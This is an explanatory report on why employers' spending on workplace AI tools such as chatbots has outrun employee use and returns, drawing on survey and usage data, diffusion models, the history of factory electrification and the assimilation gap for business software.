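# Adoption lag and employee motivation as barriers to value from workplace AI tools

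## What is adoption lag, and how large is it for workplace AI?

Adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and people using it regularly. Most workplace AI tools are chatbots and assistants built on large language models, which produce text and code on request. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and its competitors include Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Employees mostly use these tools to write and edit, look things up and work through problems. Employers usually pay a fee for each employee who gets a licence.

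Employers have bought workplace AI tools faster than employees have started using them, and returns have come more slowly still. One obvious explanation is that employees may be unwilling to learn a new tool or may doubt that it would help. The cause could also be the tools, the managers who introduce them, or the way firms organise work. Knowing where value is lost between purchase and return helps to tell these causes apart.

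### From purchase to return

An employee has access when the employer provides the tool and allows its use. Value can be lost even at this step if a firm pays for seats it never assigns, blocks the tool on the systems where people work, or fails to tell staff what it has bought. Kemp reported in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, a Gallup article, that in spring 2026 one in five US employees did not know whether their organisation had integrated AI.

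The next step is first use, which some employees never reach. Regular use, meaning at least a few times a week, is a separate step because many people try a tool, find it mediocre and go back to their old way of working.

The next step is changed work, in which the employee or team drops a task, reorders the steps, or takes on something that nobody had time for. Someone who drafts a report in one hour instead of two saves an hour, but if approval still takes three days, the customer gets the report no sooner. The last step is realised value, the gain in output, quality or cost that reaches the employer after all costs of the tool, including the licence fee, training and time spent checking the AI's mistakes. Saved hours may not add to this value, because they may go into longer breaks or documents that nobody needs.

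The employer decides who gets access to an AI tool, and employees mostly decide whether to try it and use it regularly. Whether that use changes the work and produces value depends heavily on managers, who set deadlines, staffing and targets. A disappointing return is therefore weak evidence that employees are at fault until someone has checked which of these steps failed.

### A worked example

A hypothetical firm buys 1,000 licences at $360 each a year and gives each employee 8 hours of training, valuing the employee's time at $60 an hour. Regular users save 2 hours a week for 46 weeks, and everyone else saves nothing. Of the time saved, 40% becomes useful output, which the firm also values at $60 an hour.

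| First year | 50% regular users | 20% regular users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licences | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Training time | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Hours saved | 46,000 | 18,400 |
| Hours that become useful output | 18,400 | 7,360 |
| Value of that output | $1,104,000 | $441,600 |
| Gain or loss | +$264,000 | −$398,400 |

Each regular user is worth 2 × 46 × 0.4 × $60 = $2,208 a year to the firm, and each employee costs $840, whether or not they ever open the tool. If r is the share of employees who use the tool regularly, the first-year gain is 1,000 × ($2,208r − $840). The firm breaks even when 38% of employees are regular users.

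Training costs more than the licences, so the software bill is less than half of the firm's spending. This example assumes that the firm trains its staff only once, so the break-even share falls to about 16% in the second year, and even the firm with 20% regular users makes about $82,000. At that rate, it would need almost five more years to recover its first-year loss.

A delay is expensive too. If half the staff become regular users, but only after six months, the firm gets 23 weeks of savings instead of 46, and the gain of $264,000 becomes a loss of $288,000. The result is the same if the 500 users start on day one but only 20% of their saved time, instead of 40%, becomes useful output. It is therefore impossible to tell from the total alone whether employees were slow to adopt the tool or the firm made less use of the time they saved.

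### What employees report

Gallup has asked US employees about AI since 2023, once a year at first and every quarter since mid-2025. It recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the population. In the latest results, from August 2026 (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, 53% used it at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily.

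| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily | Say their organisation has integrated AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2023 | 21% | 11% | – | – |
| Q2 2024 | – | – | 4% | 33%* |
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | 44%* |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 37% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 38% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 47% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 49% |

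*Earlier question, without a "don't know" option.

Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* puts any use of AI at work at 21% in the second quarter of 2023. One way to estimate a lag is to measure how long regular use took to reach that same level. It did so in the summer of 2025, about two years later. The adoption lag itself starts when a tool becomes available. By August 2026, 45 months after ChatGPT's release, about a third of US employees regularly used some form of AI. The rest had yet to reach regular use, and some never will because their jobs have little use for AI.

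Regular use rose by nine percentage points between the third quarter of 2025 and August 2026. At that pace, half of all employees would be regular users by about August 2028. This linear projection is unreliable, though, because the diffusion curve (the share of possible adopters who have adopted, plotted over time) is usually S-shaped.

The figures in the last column of the table from before and after mid-2025 are not directly comparable. Until then, Gallup offered only "yes" and "no" when it asked whether the organisation had implemented AI, so unsure employees had to guess. Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises* that when Gallup added "don't know" in the third quarter of 2025, 37% said yes, 40% said no and 23% did not know. The fall from 44% to 37% is therefore not evidence that organisations gave up on AI. Among those who answered yes or no, 48% said yes, which fits a rising trend. The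 49% of August 2026 is comparable with the 37% of a year before, not with the earlier 44%.

Gallup's commentary calls the gap between 49% and 32% an "integration-adoption lag", and restates the first figure as 49% of US organisations. The restatement is misleading because the 49% is a share of employees, and big employers account for a far larger share of employees than of organisations. The subtraction also understates the gap, because some of the 32% work for organisations that have not integrated AI. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* gives a better measure by looking only at organisations that make AI tools available. In those organisations, 67% of leaders (managers of other managers) used AI at least a few times a week in February 2026, against 52% of managers and 46% of individual contributors. About half of the people with access had therefore become regular users, which is close to the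 better case in the licence example.

Averages like that hide movement in and out of AI use. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed more than 30,000 employees in the Gallup panel from one survey to the next. Of the occasional users, 27.9% had moved up to frequent use by their next survey and 17.5% had gone back to never or almost never using AI. Frequent users were less likely to stop, but 7.1% of them dropped out entirely. Across the whole panel, about five employees took up AI for every two who gave it up. Some of this movement is probably noise, since a person who uses a chatbot about once a week may report a different frequency each quarter. Still, a firm that counts everyone who has ever logged in will overstate its number of regular users. Makridis also found that growth since 2024 came mainly from occasional users becoming frequent ones, while the inflow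 of new users stayed roughly flat.

Daily use of AI at work varies widely by industry. In August 2026 it was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks. The leading industries are also pulling further ahead. *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* (Kemp) put daily use at 31% in technology and 16% in professional services at the end of 2025. In the same survey, 40% of employees whose jobs could be done remotely were regular users, against 17% of those whose jobs could not. Text tools suit desk work better than shelf-stacking, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference between industries to reluctance.

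In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations with AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% (about 7% of all US employees) strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. "Strongly agree" is a high bar, and an ordinary firm may not need a transformation to make money from an AI licence. But Kemp had already observed in February, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, that the gains seemed to be within individual tasks rather than across whole workplaces. Employees are also badly placed to judge whether those gains reach their employer's accounts.

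### How much of the gap is really lag?

Measuring adoption lag requires some idea of which jobs the tool suits, because a roofer who does not use a chatbot is not necessarily behind. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) provides this for Europe. It uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which interviewed about 36,600 workers in 35 countries face to face and asked whether they used AI such as ChatGPT at work. Henseke matched the answers to a measure of each occupation's exposure, meaning the share of its jobs whose tasks a language model could substantially speed up.

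Overall, 12% of workers used such tools, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Use rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of the workforce to nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. Exposure therefore predicts use very well, but about three in four workers in the jobs best suited to the technology were still not using it. Non-use in these jobs more plausibly reflects lag than non-use in less exposed ones.

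Exposure translated into use more often among workers with higher education, those whose jobs involved problem-solving and difficult decisions, and those with a say in how their organisation ran. Henseke found the same differences between workers in the same occupation. Workers' own training also made a difference, but not after controlling for the other factors. Across countries, however, exposure translated into use more strongly where more workers received training, after adjusting for how many workers used computers most of the time. This is a correlation based on only 35 countries. Men were also more likely than women to use AI, and the gap was widest in the most exposed occupations, at 7.5 percentage points.

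AI users were more likely than non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks or created new ones, but this may be because people in fast-changing jobs take up AI sooner. Henseke used differences between occupations and countries to separate the two explanations and found no detectable effect of AI on tasks, which is consistent with the limited evidence of changed work in Gallup's data. Most of the survey interviews took place in the first half of 2024, so the adoption figures are out of date. The survey's yes-or-no question also measures first use but not regular use.

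### What account records show

Account records measure use without relying on people's memory. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI staff or paid contractors, uses the company's own data to study ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. The amount of text the product generated, measured in tokens (fragments of words), rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose nearly fourfold among organisations that were already customers in June 2025, so about half of the growth came from existing customers.

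This is good evidence that use deepens after purchase, but it is less clear that time since purchase is the cause. Growth in use sped up for early and late customers alike in early 2026, which suggests to the authors that something affected customers generally, on top of the normal spread of use inside each firm. Tokens are also a loose measure of how many people use the tools, since twice as much text could mean twice as many users or the same users asking for longer documents.

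Chatterji and colleagues also linked use to job titles at 1,764 organisations, six months after each had signed up. At the average firm, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly active users, executives 10% and early-career workers 7%. Engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11%, so use was not limited to programmers. Early-career workers sent roughly eight to nine more messages a week than the average active user in their own firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than that average.

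This does not necessarily contradict Gallup's finding that regular use is most common among leaders. Gallup counts people by how often they use AI, so a director who asks one question every morning is a daily user. In the account records, the same director is a light user compared with a trainee who sends fifteen messages in an afternoon. Also, knowing that 7% of active users are early-career workers does not tell us what share of early-career workers use AI unless we know how many the firm employs, and OpenAI does not have headcounts by role.

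Among public companies, larger ones were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but the larger buyers had fewer weekly active users per employee, counting the total workforce. Buying a tool and getting staff to use it seem to take different skills. Researchers who study business software call the difference between purchase and widespread use, measured across firms, the assimilation gap.

### What firms report

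Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of firms said yes in the period ending 3 May 2026. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% among those with four or fewer. Across sectors, it ranged from about 14% in retail to 39.7% in information. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, a July paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that just over 21% of firms used AI in the second quarter of 2026, almost exactly what firms had predicted six months earlier.

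In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a longer set of questions that the Bureau added between November 2025 and early 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those asked. They found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer functions. The share of firms using AI was 32% when each firm was weighted by its number of employees.

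The same businesses also reported whether their workers used AI in their own tasks, and this share was higher, at 23% of firms. So some firms have employees who use AI although the firm has not adopted it, which complicates explanations based on reluctant staff. Others have adopted AI without any employee using it in a task. These may include firms whose AI runs in the background, such as in a fraud filter, and firms with unused licences.

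### Why the figures disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three survey estimates of AI adoption at the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms had adopted AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, found that 41% of workers used generative AI on the job. A survey of executives found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

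Most of the difference comes from whether a survey counts firms or workers. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more have 56% of the jobs. A survey of firms therefore mostly covers tiny businesses, and a survey of workers gives much more weight to large companies, which use AI most, so both can be right. Surveys of individuals agree rather well on how often people use AI. The Real-Time Population Survey put daily use at 12% in November 2025, the same as Gallup's figure for that quarter.

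Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", then changed the wording to cover any business function. Reported use in manufacturing more than doubled at the switch, rising by 7.5 percentage points. That is too large a rise for two weeks of new adoption, so it seems likelier that factories were already using AI in their offices and had correctly left it out of their earlier answers.

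Estimates of access to workplace AI also depend on who answers the survey. Executives said that 78% of the labour force worked at firms with AI, but in the same quarter only 38% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated it. Part of the gap exists because some employees don't know, as a further 21% told Gallup. Executives may also define AI more loosely, since their figure fell to 54% when the question covered only language models. Allen adds that leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas a few years ago security concerns may have discouraged them from reporting it. He treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on access, which seems right, so the gap between 78% and 41% does not measure the share of employees who turned down a tool on offer.

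Usage logs have the opposite weakness. They record in detail what people did, but only for people who used the tool. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the occupations behind conversations with Claude against the US workforce. Computer and mathematical jobs are 3.4% of employment but accounted for 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of enterprise conversations. Food preparation workers are 8.8% of employment but accounted for 0.7% of conversations. More data from the same platform does not help, because it still leaves out people who don't use the platform. When Yin and Ogut ran the same analysis of AI and employment on logs from different platforms, the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9 among the ten versions they tried. Switching from consumer to enterprise logs at the same company reversed its sign.

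Usage logs leave out employees who have a licence but do not use it, and these are the people of most interest in studying adoption lag. Logs from one vendor also miss other vendors' tools and personal accounts, so employees who appear not to use AI may be using a chatbot on their phones. Surveys can identify these employees if they are willing to admit it, but the answers depend on memory and on what each person counts as AI. Survey samples are also often too small to reveal much about a single occupation.

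In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a survey to get some of the detail of a usage log. Because they couldn't ask each person about thousands of possible tasks, the researchers asked for each worker's occupation, looked up its ten most important tasks in a government database, and asked which of these the worker did regularly and which they had used generative AI for. The answers give the share of people who use AI for a given task among everyone who does it, including people who don't use AI.

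An individual employer can measure adoption lag better than either kind of researcher, because it has both the usage log and the staff list. It can divide regular users by licences for each team and month, and see whether the problem is that people never start using the tool or that they stop. The log won't show whether a team that uses the tool every day still produces the same work at the same speed, so someone has to look at the work itself.

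## How long did earlier technologies take to spread and pay off?

Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, about a third of US employees were using AI regularly. Whether that is slow depends on the comparison. Since the 1940s, economists and sociologists have studied how new technologies spread, starting with corn seed, on farms and in steel mills, railways, factories and offices. Most of these technologies took years to reach half of their eventual users. The electric motor, often compared with AI, took about forty years to make much difference to productivity.

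### The S-shaped curve

A diffusion curve usually starts almost flat, then steepens and finally levels off. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic function:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P(t) is the share of possible adopters who have adopted by time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. The speed of adoption depends on b, while a moves the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. Adoption reaches half of the ceiling when a + bt = 0, which is also when it grows fastest, at bK/4 a year.

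The time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling depends only on b. P equals 0.1K when e^−(a + bt) = 9, so a + bt ≈ −2.2, and it equals 0.9K when a + bt ≈ 2.2. Between those dates bt grows by about 4.4, which takes about 4.4/b years.

Suppose a tool could suit 80% of a firm's staff, so K = 80%, and that a = −4 and b = 0.5, with t in years since launch. Then 1.4% of staff use it at launch, 9.5% after four years, 40% after eight and 70% after twelve. Growing from 10% to 90% of the ceiling (from 8% to 72% of staff) takes 4.4/0.5 = 8.8 years. A straight line through the first four years would predict about 18% of staff in year eight, less than half the 40% in this example.

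K is very hard to estimate from early data, because the bottom of the curve looks much the same whether adoption will level off at 30% or 90%. The formula also counts adopters but ignores how much they use the technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow the logistic curve once intensity of use is included. Simple counts of AI users also leave out intensity.

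### Learning from others, or waiting until it pays?

Suppose people adopt a technology after learning about it from someone who already has it. The number of new adopters each year is then proportional to the number of existing adopters multiplied by the share of potential adopters who remain, or bP(1 − P/K). Growth is slow at first because there are few people to learn from, and slow at the end because there are few people left to persuade. Solving this equation gives the logistic formula. Economists call this an epidemic model because infections can spread in the same way.

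The classic evidence comes from the spread of hybrid corn seed in Iowa. The seed came out of the experimental stage in about 1927 and yielded more than the seed farmers saved from their own fields. *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, an interview study by the sociologists Ryan and Gross, found that nearly all Iowa farmers were using it a little over ten years later. Farmers mostly heard about the seed from salesmen, but it was mainly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it. The average farmer waited about five years between hearing of it and planting any. Some also stood to lose status, because many communities respected good judges of seed corn, and that skill lost its value once the seed came from a company.

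Most farmers nationwide had adopted hybrid seed about 14 years after its introduction, according to *Adopters of New Farm Ideas* by Bohlen, Coughenour and colleagues. One of those colleagues, Everett Rogers, generalised the farm studies in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. Rogers held that people adopt an innovation sooner if it is clearly better than what they have (relative advantage), fits their habits and values (compatibility), is easy to understand (low complexity), can be tried on a small scale (trialability) and has results that others can see (observability). A chatbot is very easy to try, but its results are harder for others to see, because a colleague who uses one to write a report in half the time does so on a private screen.

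Adoption can follow the same S-curve even if everyone is fully informed from the start. Suppose that potential adopters would gain different amounts, that most gains are close to the average, and that the price of the technology falls steadily. The few who gain most buy first, then the large middle group, and finally the few who gain least.

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, used the same crop to argue that profitability explains adoption. He fitted a logistic curve for each US state and for smaller crop districts, then compared places by when the curve took off, how steep it was and where it levelled off. Farmers switched faster, and more of them eventually switched, where hybrid seed raised profits more. The starting date depended largely on the seed companies. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each region's soil and climate, and companies went first to areas where they could sell a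 lot of seed cheaply. A farmer in Alabama who planted no hybrid corn in 1938 may therefore have been willing to switch but had no suitable seed to buy.

Other economists have questioned how much profit explains the spread of hybrid seed. The economic historian Sutch argues that the seed had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936, and that government promotion and the droughts of 1934 and 1936 did much to persuade farmers to adopt it. Griliches later wrote that he was not entirely happy with a formula in which adoption rises simply because time passes, and that he had also tried a model in which adoption depended directly on profitability.

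*Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) combined learning and profit in one model. A firm is more likely to adopt a technique if more of its competitors already use it and if it is more profitable, and less likely if it needs a bigger investment. Mansfield tested the model on twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. On average, half of the major firms in an industry had started using an innovation within five to ten years. But half of the major pig-iron producers took about 15 years to install the by-product coke oven, while half of the major coal producers had the continuous mining machine in about three. The pig-iron producers were large companies with engineers on staff, so it is unlikely that they were slow because they hadn't heard of the coke oven.

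A slow adoption curve is therefore weak evidence that employees are unwilling to learn, because it would look the same if they were sensibly waiting for a better tool. The workplace also differs from these studies in who does the work and who benefits. An Iowa farmer paid for the seed, did the planting and kept the harvest, whereas with workplace AI the employee does most of the learning and the employer collects much of the gain. A technology can be profitable for the firm and still unattractive to the people who have to use it, as with a waste-saving cutting die among football makers in Pakistan.

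### Why swapping the motor was not enough

A steam-powered factory in the 1890s typically had one large engine, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts ran from the shaft down to each machine. Long shafts lost a lot of power to friction, so owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine. They also had to arrange the machines by how much power each machine needed, even if this meant carrying half-finished goods back and forth. The shafts turned all day even when only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop everything.

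Many factory owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts, belts and building. They saved some fuel, but the work went on as before and productivity barely changed. A later arrangement, group drive, gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which wasted less power and let one department run while the others were idle.

The big change came with unit drive, which put a small motor on every machine. Owners could then remove the overhead shafts. Without that weight to support, a factory could be a light, single-story building. Managers could line up the machines in the order the material passed through them, and move them when the product changed.

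The economic historian Paul David described the slow spread of electric power in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), partly to explain why heavy spending on computers had done so little for measured productivity, a puzzle known as the Solow paradox. The first practical light bulbs date from 1879 and the first central power stations from 1881, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share reached 50% around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then rose quickly. David estimated that growth in electric motor capacity accounted for about half of the speed-up in productivity growth in the 1920s.

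David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that the new factories needed less fixed capital as well as less labour. A better layout reduced the need for both, whereas firms often raise output per worker by buying more equipment for each worker.

Factory electrification took forty years partly because firms with sound multi-storey buildings and working steam engines had little reason to scrap them. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, therefore spread mainly through new plants and new industries. Electricity was also expensive at first, and engineers and architects had to work out how to design factories without shafts, with few examples to copy. In this account, adoption depended little on the attitudes of machine operators, whose lathes turned whether steam or electricity moved the belt.

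A firm that gives everyone a chatbot but leaves its approvals, staffing and targets alone is much like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. Firms could in principle adapt to AI much faster, though, because changing an approval process does not require a new building. AI also saves some people time straight away, even in an unchanged process, whereas a machinist gained nothing from a new motor in the basement. But rebuilding a factory had an obvious end point, and it is less clear what an office properly organised around AI looks like. David later defended the parallel between electricity and computers against sceptics who thought the two had little in common.

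### Adoption lags across countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. They define the lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, which is closer to when people there start using it than to when most of them do. Records of the start rarely exist, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from how use grew later. Use of a new technology tends to grow steeply at first and then more slowly, so a country where it is still growing steeply probably started late.

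The average adoption lag was 47 years, or 45 in the version that Comin and Hobijn (2010) published. Lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Steam and motor ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Technologies invented ten years later had lags 4.3 years shorter on average, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explained only 18%.

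In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Railways (freight) | 1825 | 75 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
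| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |
| All 31 technologies | – | 41 years |

The 4G figure is not comparable with the others as a measure of use, because it counts everyone within reach of a 4G network, whether or not they own a phone. Other technologies also arrive sooner than they used to, but that does not guarantee that many people use them. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that the adoption lags of rich and poor countries had converged over two centuries, while the shares of people who ended up using the technologies had diverged. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

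Extending this trend to AI would be a mistake. Personal computers had an adoption lag of 14 years, and ChatGPT came out 49 years after they were invented. If the lag kept shrinking by 4.3 years per decade, it would be minus seven years for generative AI. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend cannot go on forever.

### Is AI spreading faster than the personal computer?

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared AI with earlier office technologies by reusing the wording of questions the US government had asked about computers since 1984. They counted years from what they judged to be each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022.

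Two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, about the same as the 25% who used a computer for theirs three years after the IBM PC's release. AI's lead came from outside work, where 34% of adults used it, compared with 5% for computers. Overall, 39% of adults had adopted generative AI after two years, compared with about 20% for the internet after the same length of time.

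The team revised its estimates upwards before *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* appeared in the journal *Management Science*, and concluded that AI had spread faster than the personal computer at work too. By August 2026, the team's estimate in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* was that generative AI had taken a third as long as the computer to reach about 44% of workers. That implies a little under four years for AI and about eleven for the computer.

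The result depends on the starting dates, which the researchers chose partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make the computer's spread look even slower. The 1984 survey also asked about computers in general, so some of the people who said yes were probably using mainframe terminals, which offices had before the IBM PC. Both points suggest that AI's lead is, if anything, bigger than it looks.

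But faster adoption does not mean that AI is more useful. A computer in the early 1980s was expensive, and somebody had to decide it was worth the money before an employee could use it, whereas anyone can open a free chatbot in a browser. Bick and colleagues note that similar adoption at work does not imply similar benefits. Workers also use generative AI for only 5.3% of all work hours, by the tracker's estimate.

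The logistic formula gives a rough idea of how far adoption at work still has to go. Bick and colleagues found that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. With an assumed ceiling, these two data points determine the curve.

| Assumed ceiling (K) | Speed (b) | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Reaches 90% of the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
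| 50% of workers | 0.88 | 5 | May 2026 |
| 70% of workers | 0.40 | 11 | 2030 |
| 100% of workers | 0.29 | 15 | 2034 |

The same two figures fit both a technology that has almost finished spreading and one that needs eight more years. The tracker's latest figure adds to the uncertainty, as it fell from 45% in May to 40.5% in August 2026. With roughly 3,500 workers in each survey, that drop is larger than sampling error alone would normally produce. But one quarter is not enough to show whether use at work is still growing. Gallup's figures rose over the same months, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that survey results conflict on this question.

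Differences between jobs give some evidence on the ceiling for adoption. Bick and colleagues found that 87% of computer and information research scientists used generative AI at work, but only 5% of animal caretakers did, so a ceiling of 100% is unrealistic for now. Yet workers who do the same task also differ a lot in whether they use AI. For each of about 2,000 detailed work tasks, at most 70% of the people who did it used AI, so few groups of workers look close to saturation.

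This variation doesn't fit well with the idea that people adopt a tool as soon as it suits their job. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers make a one-off effort to learn to use AI for something obviously useful, then find other uses for it. In their data, workers with at least six months' experience use AI for more of their tasks. But keen users would also tend to start earlier, so experience may not be the whole cause.

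### Were the slow cases picked because they succeeded?

Almost all of this history concerns technologies that eventually spread. Fink and colleagues deliberately limited their older data to major technologies in wide use in both rich and poor countries. Electrification is an even more selective example, since people retell its story because the payoff was late and large.

The history of the electric motor is weak evidence that disappointing returns from AI are normal and will pass, because historians tend to write about technologies that succeeded. Suppose 100 technologies disappoint their buyers for the first five years, then 20 pay off and 80 disappear. If historians write only about the 20, their readers will conclude that a slow start usually leads to success, when the true odds were one in five. Nobody knows the real proportion, because nobody has a good list of the failures.

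Selection is less of a problem for estimating how long successful technologies take. Mansfield's twelve innovations include both quick and slow ones, and the internet spread fast. If anything, the data make recent technologies look too fast, because an invention from 1990 that will take 50 years to spread widely is not in any of these datasets yet, whereas an equally slow one from 1890 is. This probably exaggerates the recent fall in adoption lags but can't explain all of the fall, because Comin and Hobijn found a similar trend among technologies from before 1950, which have had plenty of time to spread.

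The history of earlier technologies is a reasonable guide to how long a useful technology may take to produce gains, but a poor guide to whether AI will be that useful in a given firm. An employer can check whether David's explanation applies to AI without waiting forty years. The factories that gained most from electricity were those that changed their layout. If AI resembles the electric motor, teams that have reorganised their work around it should already be doing better than teams that only received licences. If they are not, the motor's history does not justify continuing to pay for AI.

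## Why has so much business software been bought and left unused?

Researchers found that firms had often paid for software that hardly anyone used. They surveyed the firms while the products were still new and nobody knew which would last, so this evidence is less skewed toward successes than the history of the electric motor.

### The assimilation gap

A firm first acquires software and then deploys it, meaning that staff start using it for real work. Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, compared the diffusion curves for these two steps. The assimilation gap is the distance between the curves, and it is larger when buyers typically take longer to deploy what they have bought.

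Suppose that 100 firms could use a new product, and that they buy and deploy it as follows:

| Year | Firms that have bought it | Firms that have deployed it | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 35 | 6 | 29 |
| 4 | 50 | 12 | 38 |
| 5 | 60 | 18 | 42 |

Judging by sales, this product is becoming standard, but after five years fewer than a third of the buyers use it. The columns add up to 165 firm-years of ownership and 38 of use, so the product sat idle 77% of the time.

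Fichman and Kemerer built their measure from the difference between the two curves. They also devised tests of whether one technology's gap is larger than another's, and whether a gap is large enough to matter. They applied these to three tools for software developers:

- Relational databases store information in linked tables that a program can search by content, so the programmer does not need to know where each record sits.
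- Fourth-generation languages (4GLs) let a programmer describe the result they want, such as a report of sales by region, in a few lines. An older language such as COBOL might need pages.
- Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools help developers draw diagrams of a system, check the design and generate code from it.

All three had a significant gap, which was moderate for relational databases and 4GLs and very pronounced for CASE tools. Relational databases later became standard in business, so a technology with a moderate gap can still become widely used. Old tools can also remain in use alongside new ones for a long time. MacDonell (1993), in *Software Development, CASE Tools and 4GLs*, surveyed about 750 organisations in New Zealand and found that CASE tools and 4GLs had spread widely, but that COBOL was still fairly common.

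Fichman and Kemerer name two characteristics of a technology that make a gap between buying and use likely. The first is increasing returns to adoption, meaning that the technology becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. A popular database, for example, has more trained programmers, more add-on products and a vendor that is less likely to go out of business. A manager who expects a product to become popular may buy it early but have good reason to wait before relying on it. If most buyers wait, the benefits of popularity come late or not at all.

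The second is a knowledge barrier, which is everything a firm must learn before it can use the technology well. A firm can buy a product in an afternoon and then need years to learn how to design systems with it. Many firms put off adoption until that burden falls. *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations* studied the adoption of object-oriented programming languages, then a new way of structuring code, at 608 information technology organisations. Those that adopted the languages despite the burden tended to have more development work over which to spread the effort of learning, more related knowledge and a wider variety of technical activities. When a technology has both characteristics, the first encourages firms to buy early and the knowledge barrier delays their use of it.

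The gap between buying software and using it may close with time. Mithani and Ravichandran (2010), in *Population Firm Interaction and the Dynamics of Assimilation Gap*, simulated a market in which firms copy each other's purchases and later learn from each other's experience. The gap widened at first and then narrowed. It peaked earlier for products with a clear advantage over what firms already had, and later for complex ones. But these firms were simulated, and real firms can learn from successful users only if some firms have used the software successfully.

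### Why CASE tools stayed on the shelf

The trade press of the 1980s and early 1990s promised large productivity gains from CASE tools. Kemerer, in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (1992), cites a study that found little use of CASE tools and techniques one year after firms introduced them. Nobody used 70% of them, only one group used another 25%, and the remaining 5% were widely used but below capacity. In a separate survey of more than 200 leading organisations, under a quarter of staff used upper CASE tools, which support planning and design.

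Howard and Rai (1993), in *Promise and problems*, wrote to 2,740 information systems departments in the United States and found the same pattern of tools being widely bought but rarely used day to day. The most used CASE tools were diagramming aids, which are also the ones that one analyst can use without anyone else changing how they work.

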